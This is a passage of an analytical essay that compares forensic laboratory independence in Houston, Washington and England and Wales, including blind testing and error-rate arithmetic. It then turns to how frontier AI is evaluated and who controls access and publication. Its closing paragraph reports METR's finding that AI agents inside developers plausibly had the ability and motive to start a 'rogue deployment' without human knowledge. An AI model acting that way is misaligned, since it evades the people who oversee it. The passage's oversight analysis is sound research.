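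How a laboratory responds to errors looks more important. It can survive many mistakes if outsiders trust it to report them. Houston amended 65 reports in 2017, told the district attorney and the state, and kept working. In Washington, ANAB suspended the whole laboratory partly because of the alleged concealment, although the original dispute concerned a single unit.

The reason Houston was more open is less clear. Stout favours openness and has been at the Center since 2015, whereas Washington lost two directors in six years. But laboratories keep their directors partly because they avoid disaster. Texas law also gave Houston less choice. Laboratories there must report serious errors to the state commission, and courts can't admit many kinds of forensic evidence unless the laboratory is accredited. Washington had an accreditor and an advisory board, but the outside check that worked was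 a prosecutor's office willing to pay for second opinions.

Money appears to explain less of the difference between the two laboratories. Both cities have complained of too little funding, and no published figures compare their spending for the same work.

Houston's better record may also be partly due to luck or lighter scrutiny. The US Attorney's Office had outside experts examine the evidence from real cases and repeat Washington's comparisons. Houston's firearms work has not been tested in the same way, so nobody can be sure how it would fare.

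Austin may eventually help distinguish between these explanations. Its police DNA laboratory closed permanently and lost nearly all its staff because of concerns over an audit, according to Austin Monitor's *The implosion of Austin's crime lab* (2017). In 2021 the city moved its forensic work into a separate department, which gave Austin a legal form like Washington's under the same state rules as Houston.

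## What happened when England and Wales left forensic science to a market?

Houston and Washington each moved forensic work from the police to another public body. In England and Wales, the government instead closed its national forensic service in 2012 and left police forces to buy tests from private companies or do the work themselves. The companies had their own owners and managers, but they depended on the police for most of their work.

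### From public service to closure

By the 1960s nine laboratories did most of the forensic work in England and Wales. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, paid for eight of them, which became known as the Forensic Science Service. London's Metropolitan Police ran the ninth. MPs later wrote that the service was meant to separate forensic science from the police.

The service was respected, but in 1989 a committee of MPs found that it could not meet demand and supported charging for its work. Charging began in 1991. Each police force got its own forensic budget and could choose its supplier, according to *Forensic Science in England and Wales* (2025), the report of the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science, an inquiry set up by a parliamentary group on miscarriages of justice. Forces spent less, and rivals appeared, often staffed by scientists who had left the public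 service. The first rival to offer a full range of tests opened in 1997–98. In 2005 the government turned the Forensic Science Service into a state-owned company.

The company lost money, even after a £50 million government grant in 2008. In December 2010, when it still had about 60% of the market, ministers announced that they would close it. They said it was losing £2 million a month and that they wanted no state interest in a forensic supplier after March 2012. A committee of MPs later called the £2 million figure flawed and simplistic. The closure cost an estimated £78 million, more than three years of losses even at the ministers' figure.

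Ministers made the decision without telling the Lord Chief Justice, the Director of Public Prosecutions or the forensic science regulator, according to The Justice Gap, a law magazine. Lord Hanson, who was police minister in 2009–10, recalls in Hansard's *National Police Service Debate* (2026) that he rejected a proposal to privatise the service.

### How the police kept their power as buyers

At first, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, competition cleared backlogs and lowered prices, and private laboratories developed methods that helped solve old murders. The Westminster Commission on Forensic Science still thinks a healthy market is the best way to provide forensic science. Angela Gallop, one of its two chairs, is known for setting up and running forensic laboratories, so she is not a neutral judge of private provision, but she knows how the contracts worked.

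To invite bids, the police and suppliers had to divide forensic work into tests with prices. A DNA profile is easy to price, but deciding how the DNA got onto a knife is much harder to price because it depends on a scientist's judgement and takes an unpredictable amount of time. Police buyers also tended to assume that any accredited laboratory was good enough, so the cheapest bid usually won. Spending an extra hour questioning a result therefore raised a laboratory's costs without improving its chance of winning the next contract.

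Suppliers could not easily refuse a low price. They had to pay for equipment, accreditation and trained staff whether or not the police sent samples, and they had few other customers. Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. A supplier in that position may accept a price that covers the chemicals and the analyst's time but not training or research. Some suppliers sold some tests below cost and made up the difference on others, often DNA tests. The commission adds that a supplier who complained too loudly about police spending risked falling out of favour.

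Private ownership meant that a police chief could not dismiss or promote the scientists, but the police still chose which items to test, how much to pay and, in effect, which companies survived. They could therefore influence the companies without any detective asking for a particular result. Competing private AI verifiers would be in much the same position if developers were their main customers.

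Between 2005 and 2010, total police spending on forensic science fell from £355 million to £319 million, while the part that went to outside suppliers fell from £190 million to £138 million. Spending on outside suppliers then fell by another 40% between 2010 and 2016. The government had predicted an external market worth £110 million in 2015. In 2013–14, forces bought only about £60 million of services through the national purchasing framework, though they also bought some outside it.

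In 2019 the managing director of Cellmark, one of the three main suppliers, told a House of Lords inquiry that prices had fallen by 30% to 40% in six or seven years. Eurofins, another of the three, reported falls of 70% to 90% in some areas since the last years of the public service. Suppliers have an interest in complaining about low prices, and some of the drop may reflect cheaper technology. But two of the three main suppliers have become insolvent or come close to it since 2018, which suggests that prices had fallen too low to cover their costs.

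The evidence that quality fell is less direct. The commission heard that forces routinely avoided complex analysis, and that specialisms such as fibres were dying out because police rarely bought them. One force could send only nine drug-driving samples a month because its supplier had no more capacity. Failing to do tests can let a guilty person go free or leave an innocent one without helpful evidence, but it doesn't show that private scientists slanted the tests they did. In a *New Scientist* survey around the time of the closure, 28% of the forensic scientists who responded said they sometimes felt pressure to produce a particular result. That pressure can't be attributed to a market that had barely begun to operate without the public service.

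### When suppliers fail

Key Forensic Services, the smallest of the three main suppliers, ran out of money in 2018. Its administrators warned the Home Office that liquidation could be catastrophic for the courts, because the police might lose access to evidence in thousands of cases. The London mayor's office lent £1.8 million to keep the company running until a private group, CorpAcq, bought it. Key has since returned to profit by offering fewer services and concentrating on high-volume testing, including a contract worth about £16 million a year to test prisoners for drugs.

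More recently, Cellmark came close to insolvency and Eurofins bought it. The competition authority allowed the purchase because it expected Cellmark to leave the market anyway and saw no better buyer. Eurofins now does more than 80% of the forensic work that police outsource, although the policy was supposed to replace a dominant public supplier with competition.

The market had other problems besides money. The Forensic Capability Network's *five key issues forensics*, an article on a police website, lists alleged data manipulation at another company, Randox Testing Services, and a cyber attack on Eurofins that caused a backlog. If the allegations against Randox are true, they are another example, like Annie Dookhan's case in Massachusetts, of how an analyst can falsify results without working for the police.

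Eurofins' bargaining position is weak, even though a monopoly should in theory have more power than three struggling competitors. The commission calculates that a 10% drop in demand would soon push the company's forensic business into loss. The police can cause such a drop by taking more work in-house.

### The return of police laboratories

Police forces had always done some forensic work, mainly fingerprints and crime scenes. After the closure they did more, including first examinations of evidence and simple analysis of phones and computers. The Metropolitan Police expanded its own laboratories and now employs 1,300 forensic staff, more than any other provider in the country.

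Police forces had understandable reasons to do forensic work themselves: their budgets were shrinking, outside laboratories could be slow, and suppliers might go bankrupt. One force told inspectors that some results took 12 months or more and that it had to pay extra for faster work. Private companies replied that the cost comparison was unfair because police laboratories could use police premises for free and delay paying for accreditation.

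The police came to do most forensic science themselves after the closure of a service that was meant to keep it separate from them. In 2010 outside suppliers received about 43% of police forensic spending. By early 2026 they received about a sixth, or £90 million out of £550 million, according to figures that Sarah Jones, the policing minister, gave in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2026). The two figures may not cover the same activities, because digital work has grown so much, but the outside share has clearly fallen.

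The Westminster Commission describes a case in which a police-led laboratory's report greatly overstated the significance of a DNA finding in favour of the prosecution, and only a scientist working for the defence noticed. The laboratory made changes afterwards. One case can't show how common such errors are, but defendants can't count on having an expert who will catch them. Legal aid pays defence experts less than prosecutors pay theirs, and it normally requires defence lawyers to get three quotes, so defence work also tends to go to the cheapest bidder.

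### What the Forensic Science Regulator can do

The Forensic Science Regulator is a public official who sets quality standards for forensic work in England and Wales, but for years the Regulator could only advise. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2018), Itiel Dror, who ran the fingerprint experiments, praised the Regulator's guidance on bias but pointed out that nobody had to follow it. The committee called for the Regulator to have legal powers in *Forensic science and the criminal justice system* (2019), and the UK Government backed an MP's bill to create them. The powers took effect in October 2023.

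The Regulator can now set a binding code for private laboratories and police units, investigate them, and issue notices requiring them to comply. The code covers independence and impartiality as well as technical methods. Home Office officials say police forces responded when the Regulator intervened over methods of estimating vehicle speeds.

The Regulator has no authority over prices, contracts or the division of work between police and suppliers, which are the main sources of the police's power as buyers. The commission wants the Regulator to take on economic regulation too, as the Lords committee did in 2019. Even the existing powers are hard to use in full, because stopping Eurofins from working would leave most forces without a laboratory, and stopping a police force's own unit would halt that force's investigations. The commission says the Regulator had already let the accreditation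 timetable slip for fear of disruption. The barrister Miller (2026) notes in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* that the office has 14 staff and a budget that covers little beyond their pay.

The stricter rules also slowed examiners down. Under the first version of the code, examining an ordinary burglary scene took three or four hours instead of 45 minutes, and an examiner who used to visit six or seven burglaries a day could manage two. The Regulator relaxed that part of the code in 2025.

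### Two inquiries and a white paper

After two and a half years of work, the Westminster Commission reported in June 2025 that forensic science was in a "graveyard spiral", in which budget cuts weakened suppliers, so police took more work in-house, which weakened the suppliers further. Its 34 recommendations included an immediate end to the growth of police laboratories, prices that reflect the full cost of the work, and a national institute to direct research and protect rare skills. In the long run, it wanted all forensic work, including crime scene and fingerprint work, taken out of police control. It did not want to bring back the Forensic Science Service, whose backlogs and mistakes it had also described.

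The UK Government's policing white paper of January 2026 instead proposed a National Police Service, a new force that would also run a national forensics service. The 43 local forces in England and Wales have about 4,000 forensic practitioners between them, and each force decides what forensic work to buy and what to do in-house. The government argues that this wastes money on duplicate administration and slows the spread of new techniques.

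Jones had explained much of the reasoning to the Lords committee on 7 January. In her view, the decisions of 2010–12 failed because the Home Office gave up responsibility for forensic science and lost the means to manage it. Ministers did not know exactly how much police forces spent or how long cases waited. A national service could collect the same data everywhere, plan training, and tell suppliers how much work to expect.

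Jones also expected one national buyer to get better value. The Metropolitan Police is large enough to make Eurofins promise innovation and pass some work to smaller firms, and Jones wanted that kind of influence for the whole country. A national buyer might also speed up analysis, because police in one area could learn from another that works faster. According to the UK Government, about 20,000 phones, computers and other devices are awaiting analysis at any time.

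Jones said that a laboratory could be impartial while remaining part of the police, and cited Finland as an example. She relied on the Regulator's code, better training, and a national team that scientists could go to with concerns about local pressure. She called the separate Scottish system perfectly decent and did not rule out adopting something like it later.

The case for scale is convincing on administration but less so on price. Combining 43 buyers into one would strengthen the bargaining power that helped to bankrupt suppliers, unless the new service chose to pay more than it had to. The government has not said how much it expects to save on forensic work. The £350 million it often mentions is a target for police purchasing in general.

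The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee reported on 17 February 2026. It welcomed a national service but wanted it to operate independently of the police, with a national institute set up that year so that repairs could begin sooner. Its press notice, *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*, recommends learning from Scotland's "sterile corridor" between investigators and scientists. Scottish forensic staff share buildings and some office services with the police but report separately to the public authority that oversees both. The service handles about 22,000 cases a year on a budget of £45 million. The commission found it fully accredited and better staffed than its English counterparts, though still short of capacity in toxicology. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether Scottish findings are more accurate.

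The government's reply of 21 April, apparently its latest formal decision, confirmed that the national forensics service will sit within the National Police Service. According to Miller, the government showed little enthusiasm for the sterile corridor, preferring to rely on the Regulator, and largely ignored the proposal for an interim institute. Miller adds that the new arrangements will not be fully in place until 2034. Chemistry World's *Fragmented forensics in England and Wales has led to ‘postcode lottery’* also reports that the service is probably years away and that its form is still unclear.

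Gallop wrote to Jones calling the plan "a major misstep", according to The Justice Gap's *Why is the government ignoring evidence-based reports warning against police control* (2026). She proposed that the Home Office set prices, after consulting suppliers, and divide the work among accredited laboratories, as she says Germany does for DNA. Laboratories would stay private, but they could no longer win work by undercutting each other, and police forces could no longer threaten to switch laboratories. The Gujarat experiment similarly gave auditors fixed fees and assigned clients. The difference is that the Home Office is also responsible for cutting crime and for police budgets, so it would have its own reasons to keep the price low.

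## Does separation by itself make findings more reliable?

Houston, Washington and England each tried a different arrangement, under different managers, budgets and laws, so their results can't isolate the effect of separation. That would require comparing the work of many laboratories, some run by the police and others not. Warren tried this in a 2014 working paper, *Forensic Laboratory Independence, Control, and the Quality of Forensic Testimony*, by comparing what analysts from different kinds of laboratory had told juries. Warren wrote that no empirical analysis then existed to guide the change that the National Academies had recommended in 2009.

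### Testimony against innocent people

The data came from *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009), by Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Peter Neufeld, a co-founder of the Innocence Project. They collected transcripts of 137 trials in which a forensic analyst testified for the prosecution and DNA tests later cleared the defendant. They classed testimony as invalid if the analyst's conclusion misstated the data or had no data to support it.

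In Gary Dotson's 1979 rape trial, for example, the laboratory did its test properly, but the analyst's testimony about the result was misleading. The analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which about 11% of white people have. But the victim was also type B, and the sample mixed her fluids with the semen. The type B substances could all have been hers, so any man could have been the source, yet the analyst implied that the test had ruled out 89% of men.

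Analysts gave invalid testimony in 82 of the 137 trials, or 60%. The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts at 52 laboratories, medical practices and hospitals, so a few bad analysts cannot explain the figure. Both authors had represented some of the defendants, but they set their rules for reviewing testimony in advance and put the transcripts online.

Warren identified each witness's employer and counted the witness's testimony on each type of evidence separately. This gave 193 pieces of testimony, of which 47.7% were valid. The table compares each kind of employer with laboratories tied to the local police. Its counts are approximate because the paper gives them as percentages.

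| Employer | Pieces of testimony | Valid share compared with local police laboratories | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local police laboratory | about 68 | – | – |
| State laboratory | about 95 | 3 points lower | 9 points |
| Local public laboratory independent of the police | about 13 | 4 points higher | 16 points |
| Private laboratory or practitioner | about 16 | 36 points higher | 12 points |
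| Federal laboratory | about 3 | 21 points higher | 28 points |

About 45% of the testimony from state and local public laboratories was valid, compared with more than 80% from private ones. Laboratories independent of the police did not do detectably better than police laboratories. Warren suggests that formal independence may not be enough to protect a public laboratory from whatever makes its testimony poor.

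That reading puts a lot of weight on 13 pieces of testimony. The standard error measures how far chance might have moved the estimate, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side:

0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.16 = −0.27 to +0.35

Independent laboratories could therefore have been anywhere from 27 points worse than police laboratories to 35 points better. If 45% of testimony from police laboratories was valid, that range runs from 18% to 80% for independent ones. A comparison this small would miss the improvement more often than not even if independence had raised the share from 45% to 75%. Adjusting for the year, the crime and the type of evidence raises the estimate to 14 points in favour of independent laboratories, but the standard error is 17 points, so the adjusted estimate is no more informative.

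State laboratories, only some of which belonged to the state police, supplied almost half of the testimony. According to the paper's abstract, laboratories under the state police performed about as well as independent ones, but the paper's regressions treat all state laboratories as one group. The obvious next analysis of the same data would separate the state police laboratories from the other state laboratories.

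The private result is statistically much stronger, though it also depends on few cases. Private analysts gave valid testimony in all 11 instances involving blood typing, hair or DNA, but private dentists' testimony about bite marks was valid in only two of five. The prosecution paid all of them, so the result can't show that testimony improves when the prosecution isn't paying. Prosecutors may have gone to private laboratories for specialists, or for newer tests whose results were easier to explain.

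The sample also includes only trials that ended with the conviction of an innocent person. It leaves out any case in which an analyst's careful account led a jury to acquit or a prosecutor to drop the charge, so independent laboratories might have prevented many wrongful convictions that these figures don't show. Garrett and Neufeld warn that their cases are unrepresentative in other ways too, since 93% involved a sexual assault, and that the cases can't be used to estimate how common invalid testimony was. They also read a smaller set of trials from Virginia, Texas and Missouri in which nobody had been exonerated. In those trials, 47% of testimony from state laboratories and 35% from local ones was valid, so testimony in the trials of innocent people was probably not unusually bad. Only three of these cases used private laboratories.

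The trials are also old. They took place between 1978 and 1999, half of them between 1984 and 1990, and most of the testimony concerned blood typing and hair comparison, which DNA testing has largely replaced in sexual assault cases. The share of valid testimony rose by about three percentage points a year over the period. Any difference between police and independent laboratories in these trials is therefore a poor guide to the difference now.

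### Could separation let more guilty people go free?

*Potential Unintended Consequences of the Movement Toward Forensic Laboratory Independence* (2015), an article in *Police Quarterly*, makes the fullest case against the National Academies' recommendation. It distinguishes errors of due process, such as convicting an innocent person or punishing someone too harshly, from errors of impunity, which spare the guilty. It argues that the recommendation focuses on the first kind and largely ignores the second, and that following it without caution "might produce an imbalance".

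Separation could make it harder for examiners and detectives to share information. A firearms examiner in the same building as the detectives can tell them the same afternoon that one gun was used in two shootings, and the detectives can tell the examiner which of forty cartridge cases matters most. If the laboratory belongs to another agency, the same exchange may require a form and a wait. The examiner may also never learn whether a report helped to solve a case, and so may keep doing tests that help no one.

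The article uses studies of how police and laboratories handle sexual assault kits and ballistic evidence only to illustrate what separation might do. These examples are a reason for caution in carrying out the reform, but they don't measure harm, and the article's title calls the consequences "potential".

Police control has not ensured that evidence gets tested either. Garrett cites a national survey by Kevin Strom and Matthew Hickman, who estimated that 18% of unsolved rapes over five years, or about 27,600 cases, involved forensic evidence that the police had never sent to a laboratory. For unsolved homicides, the share with unanalysed evidence was 14%, or nearly 4,000 cases. The Los Angeles police, who had run their own laboratory since the 1920s, accidentally destroyed more than 1,000 sexual assault kits. An independent laboratory could not test kits that the police keep in storage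 either. By 2019, 26 states had passed laws requiring an inventory of untested kits, which addresses the problem without changing who runs the laboratories.

The two kinds of error also overlap. When a false match leads to an innocent person being convicted of rape, the rapist usually stays free, so anything that reduces false matches also prevents some errors of impunity. The real conflict arises when a stricter laboratory refuses to do some tests or does them more slowly.

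Giannelli considers complete separation difficult and proposes that laboratories that stay inside a police agency have as much autonomy as possible and follow scientific norms, including procedures against every type of bias. This compromise is sensible given how little anyone knows about the effect of separation, but it depends on those procedures working as well under a police chief as they would under an independent board.

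### What the examiner knows, and when

The simplest procedure is to keep irrelevant information away from the examiner. According to Garrett, the National Commission on Forensic Science considered information irrelevant to a task if the examiner doesn't need it to reach a conclusion, or if it helps only in drawing conclusions from something other than the physical evidence. By this standard, a confession is irrelevant to comparing fingerprints, even if it is true. The jury will hear about the confession anyway, and if it has also influenced the examiner to find a match, the jury will in effect count it twice.

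Someone other than the examiner has to read the whole file and decide what the examiner needs. Dividing the work this way is harder for a small police unit with one or two examiners than for a large laboratory, and the difficulty has little to do with who owns the laboratory.

Some information can mislead an examiner who cannot do without it. Nobody can compare a crime-scene print with a suspect's print without looking at the suspect's print. Sequential unmasking deals with this by controlling the order. For fingerprints, it works roughly as follows:

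1. A colleague who will not make the comparison removes irrelevant information from the request.
2. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, decides whether it is clear enough to use, and records its features.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
4. If the comparison draws the examiner's attention to something new in the crime-scene print, the examiner records it separately from the original notes.

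The order matters because a smudged print is ambiguous. An examiner who has just seen a ridge ending in the suspect's print may think they see the same one in the smudge, and then count it as evidence of a match. The Justice Department's inspector general found this sort of circular reasoning in the FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield. Partly as a result, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, according to *Biased and Biasing*, a paper on how bias spreads through investigations.

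Researchers have since extended the method to experts who do not compare two samples. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes three criteria for what an expert should see first: the information should be the least biasing, most objective and most relevant available. A forensic pathologist, for example, should examine the body before learning anything else about the death.

Sequential unmasking can't make a weak method valid, and a determined examiner could still slant the first set of notes. But it produces a record of what the examiner saw before knowing the answer the police expected, and a defence lawyer can ask for that record.

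### Testing examiners without telling them

None of these procedures shows how often a laboratory is wrong. In ordinary casework nobody knows the right answer, so the only way to measure the error rate is to give examiners samples whose answers are already known. In 2014, 95% of American laboratories used declared tests, in which the examiner knows the sample is a test, according to federal figures that Garrett quotes. Only 10% used blind tests, down from 27% in 2002.

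Declared tests are likely to overstate a laboratory's accuracy, because people take more care when they know someone is marking their work. These tests also leave out everything that happens before the sample reaches the examiner. A 1977 national study sent laboratories both declared and blind samples and found that false positives and false negatives were both more common on the blind ones.

Houston has the best-documented blind programme. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory disguises tests as real cases. Staff in its quality division, which is separate from the sections that do the testing, invent a suspect using a fake-name website and pick a Houston street address from an online map. The police records system supplies a genuine case number. For a drunk-driving test, the staff buy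 blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and seal the tubes in a standard police kit. The laboratory analyses these kits without a request, but most other kinds of evidence need one. The staff make the request in the name of a real officer, who has agreed to this and is warned that an analyst may call with questions.

Fingerprint tests were harder to devise. The laboratory entered its own employees' prints in the local police database under five false identities. It had to limit these tests to burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes, because prints from violent crimes also go to the state and federal databases, which hold the employees' prints under their real names.

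The laboratory aims for blind tests to make up about 5% of each section's casework. An analyst who spots one and explains how gets a Starbucks gift card, while an analyst who wrongly reports a real case as a test pays a dollar. Analysts could recognize early tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the staff began writing with their nondominant hand. Another test included a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody using it would put their fingers. A firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although the examiner had never handled that gun.

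By the end of 2018, the laboratory had submitted 973 of these tests and completed 901. Analysts had recognized 51 as tests. Hundl and colleagues, most of whom worked at the laboratory, report that the results of all 901 completed tests were satisfactory.

That is an impressive record, but a "satisfactory" result could include mistakes. In one drug case, the supervisor and the analyst both missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint work and went ahead with a test that made that work impossible. In another case, an analyst copied only some of the text messages on a phone. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases, but neither counted as a failure. When an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, the laboratory concluded that its own staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it. That may well be right, but the laboratory was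 grading a test that it had set and its own analyst had taken.

The laboratory also has examiners check some of each other's firearms conclusions without seeing the first examiner's notes. In 8 of 40 such checks, the two examiners initially disagreed, and they settled every disagreement by discussion. Under the usual procedure, the second examiner can read the first one's conclusion beforehand, so some of those disagreements would probably not have come up.

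Firearms tests raise a further difficulty because examiners can answer "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners never matched bullets or cartridge cases from different guns, and never ruled out a pair from the same gun. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 (43%) of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer. The laboratory accepts that answer as satisfactory if the markings justify it.

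Inconclusive answers were much more common when the items came from different guns. Examiners matched items from the same gun 69% of the time, but ruled out a match between items from different guns only 26% of the time. For a suspect whose gun was not the murder weapon, the most likely result was therefore an inconclusive report. The laboratory had deliberately included difficult items, such as bullets from Glock pistols, whose barrels mark bullets poorly, and an honest "inconclusive" is far better than a false match. But a record of no errors is weaker evidence of reliability if examiners can answer "inconclusive" on the hard items.

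Examiners may call more comparisons inconclusive when they suspect a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports on a reanalysis of the Houston data by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, working with Peter Stout, the laboratory's president, and others. Examiners who realized they were handling a test were 43.5% more likely to call a comparison inconclusive. But only 3 of the 11 examiners spotted any tests, and a sample odd enough to look like a test may also be harder to compare. Other researchers dispute the findings, and by March 2026 the journal that published the reanalysis had opened an investigation into concerns about it. Stout thinks something changes when examiners know, but cautions that such a small group may not represent the roughly 900 firearms examiners in the country.

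A blind test can also expose faults unrelated to the examiner. In Houston's fingerprint tests, more than 92% of the prints were good enough to search in the database. Based on the prints' quality, 53.4% of the searches should have succeeded, but fewer did, according to CSAFE (2025), a federally funded centre for forensic statistics.

### What a clean record can prove

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, predicts that the Houston programme will eventually yield an error rate for each discipline. How soon depends on the number of tests.

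A laboratory that completes 300 blind tests without an error may still make occasional mistakes. If its true error rate is *p* and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of no errors in 300 tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below about 1%. It could easily be 0.5%, because a laboratory with that rate would make no errors in 300 tests more than a fifth of the time.

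Dividing three by the number of error-free tests gives a quick approximation. The next table gives the exact calculation for Houston's results through 2018, excluding tests that analysts recognized as tests.

| Type of work | Satisfactory tests that analysts did not spot | Error rate probably below |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 368 | 0.8% |
| Drugs | 253 | 1.2% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 106 | 2.8% |
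| Firearms | 22 | 13% |
| DNA and other biology | 16 | 17% |

The disciplines that rely most on instruments have the most tests. For firearms, where the examiner's judgement matters most, the results were compatible with an error rate as high as one in eight. Adding later results up to 2021 lowers that limit to about 6%. The Houston Forensic Science Center reports that it submitted 12 blind firearms tests in 2025. At that pace, it would need 25 years to submit 300.

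Pooling results across disciplines and applying the total to each one would be wrong, because hundreds of correct blood alcohol results are not evidence that the laboratory examines bullets accurately. Garrett cites a 2017 talk in which Stout said, with 95% confidence, that the laboratory's error rate was below 0.2%. By the same arithmetic, supporting that claim would take about 1,500 tests without an error, and the laboratory had completed only 901 tests by the end of 2018.

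The calculation also assumes that the tests are as hard as real cases. Houston's DNA tests, for example, used samples from a single person, so they don't measure how well its analysts interpret the mixtures that caused trouble in Washington. And if most tests contain the drug or the matching print, a clean record mainly shows that the laboratory rarely misses a drug or a match, not how often it reports one that isn't there.

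Stout has estimated that the programme costs between $500,000 and $1 million a year. Most of that must be labour, since the most expensive supplies, the blood samples for toxicology, cost about $29,000 in 2018. The programme also depends on the police, who provide case numbers, the use of officers' names, and drugs and guns that they would otherwise destroy. A police laboratory could get all of this more easily, so separation may make blind testing slightly harder to arrange. But separation could give the laboratory a director with less reason to fear an embarrassing result.

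### Checks from outside

Accreditation is the most widespread outside check, and the weakest. The accrediting body reviews a laboratory's manual, procedures, equipment and staff training, and confirms that the laboratory does what it says it does. Many unaccredited laboratories belong to local police, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Police Crime Lab Accreditation Initiative* (2024), but police laboratories can earn accreditation, as those in Boise and Salt Lake City have. Washington's separate laboratory was also accredited, and its accreditor acted in 2021 on problems that prosecutors had reported. The main international standard is also vague about what a laboratory owes the people affected by an error. Garrett notes that it requires laboratories only to "address the consequences", and wants an explicit duty to correct the error and notify lawyers and the court.

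State commissions can go further, but few do. Garrett counted 13 states, plus Washington, D.C., that had a forensic science commission or similar body in 2020. Only the bodies in Texas, Missouri, Washington state and Washington, D.C. reviewed complaints themselves. The others mostly gave advice, met rarely or left investigations to someone else.

The Texas Forensic Science Commission shows what an active commission can do on a small budget, a little over half a million dollars in the 2025 financial year. One of its seats goes to a nominee of the state's criminal defence lawyers (*14th Annual Report*, 2025). Its *Commission Investigative Reports* for 2025 include a complaint about blood alcohol testing at a state police laboratory in Houston and problems that two other laboratories disclosed themselves. One of those two was Harris County's, which the medical examiner's institute runs. The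 commission thus applies the same scrutiny to police laboratories and to laboratories separate from the police.

The defendant provides the last check and has the strongest reason to find a mistake. In the trials that Garrett and Neufeld studied, defence lawyers seldom questioned invalid testimony, and courts routinely refused to pay for defence experts. Only 19 defendants had one. All 19 experts gave valid testimony, and they often pointed out flaws in the prosecution analysts' testimony. The juries still convicted, but this partly reflects how the sample was formed, since it excludes defendants whose experts persuaded the jury.

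A second expert can do much more with the evidence itself than with the first laboratory's report. At Marlon Pendleton's trial, the analyst testified that there was too little evidence to test. Pendleton spent ten years in prison before a DNA test proved the analyst wrong. Retesting requires the laboratory to preserve part of each sample, hand over its full notes and tell the defence before using up what is left. It also requires a court willing to pay for the expert. A legislature could impose all of the laboratory's duties on a police laboratory without making it independent, and an independent laboratory that ignored them would leave a defendant like Pendleton no better off.

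## Who evaluates frontier AI today, and on whose terms?

A crime laboratory can hand over part of a blood sample for retesting, but an unreleased AI model stays on its developer's computers. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues write in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

Four kinds of evaluator test frontier AI in late 2026. The table gives the usual terms for each, though agreements differ between companies and even from one report to the next.

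| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Developer | The fullest | Developer |
| Nonprofits such as METR | Developer invites or accepts them | Donors, though developers supply free use of their models | By agreement; at most, internal data and interviews with staff | Evaluator writes the report; developer can often redact it and has sometimes held a veto |
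| Commercial firms | The client, which may be the developer or a customer | The client | Set by contract | Usually the client |
| Government institutes | Government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | By voluntary agreement, sometimes before release | Government, within its agreement with the developer |

### Developers testing themselves

The public gets most of its information about AI models and their risks from the companies that build them, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports that argue for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. In its February 2026 report, the company concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

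METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's report alone therefore gave readers poor grounds for believing a conclusion that was probably true.

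Companies also decide which safety incidents to disclose. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI identified six new incidents and proposed a voluntary scheme for reporting them, with outside auditors for the complicated ones. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that the proposal was good but depended entirely on the companies' goodwill.

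### Nonprofits and commercial firms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on its website as past partners in risk assessments. Donors fund it. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one group of donors, and METR's *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR says on its fundraising page that it does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

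The companies give METR free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure use. Adan and colleagues consider a charitable grant to be under the evaluator's control, but credits from a provider only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. METR could lose its access and keep all its income, but it would then have far less to report.

METR's control over its own reports has varied. Its head, Beth Barnes, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that none of its work so far amounted to meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements gave it no formal right to raise an alarm. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out some details, including long extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, writing for METR on the forum LessWrong, said the omissions had not affected its conclusions.

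In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR's published conclusion, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge).

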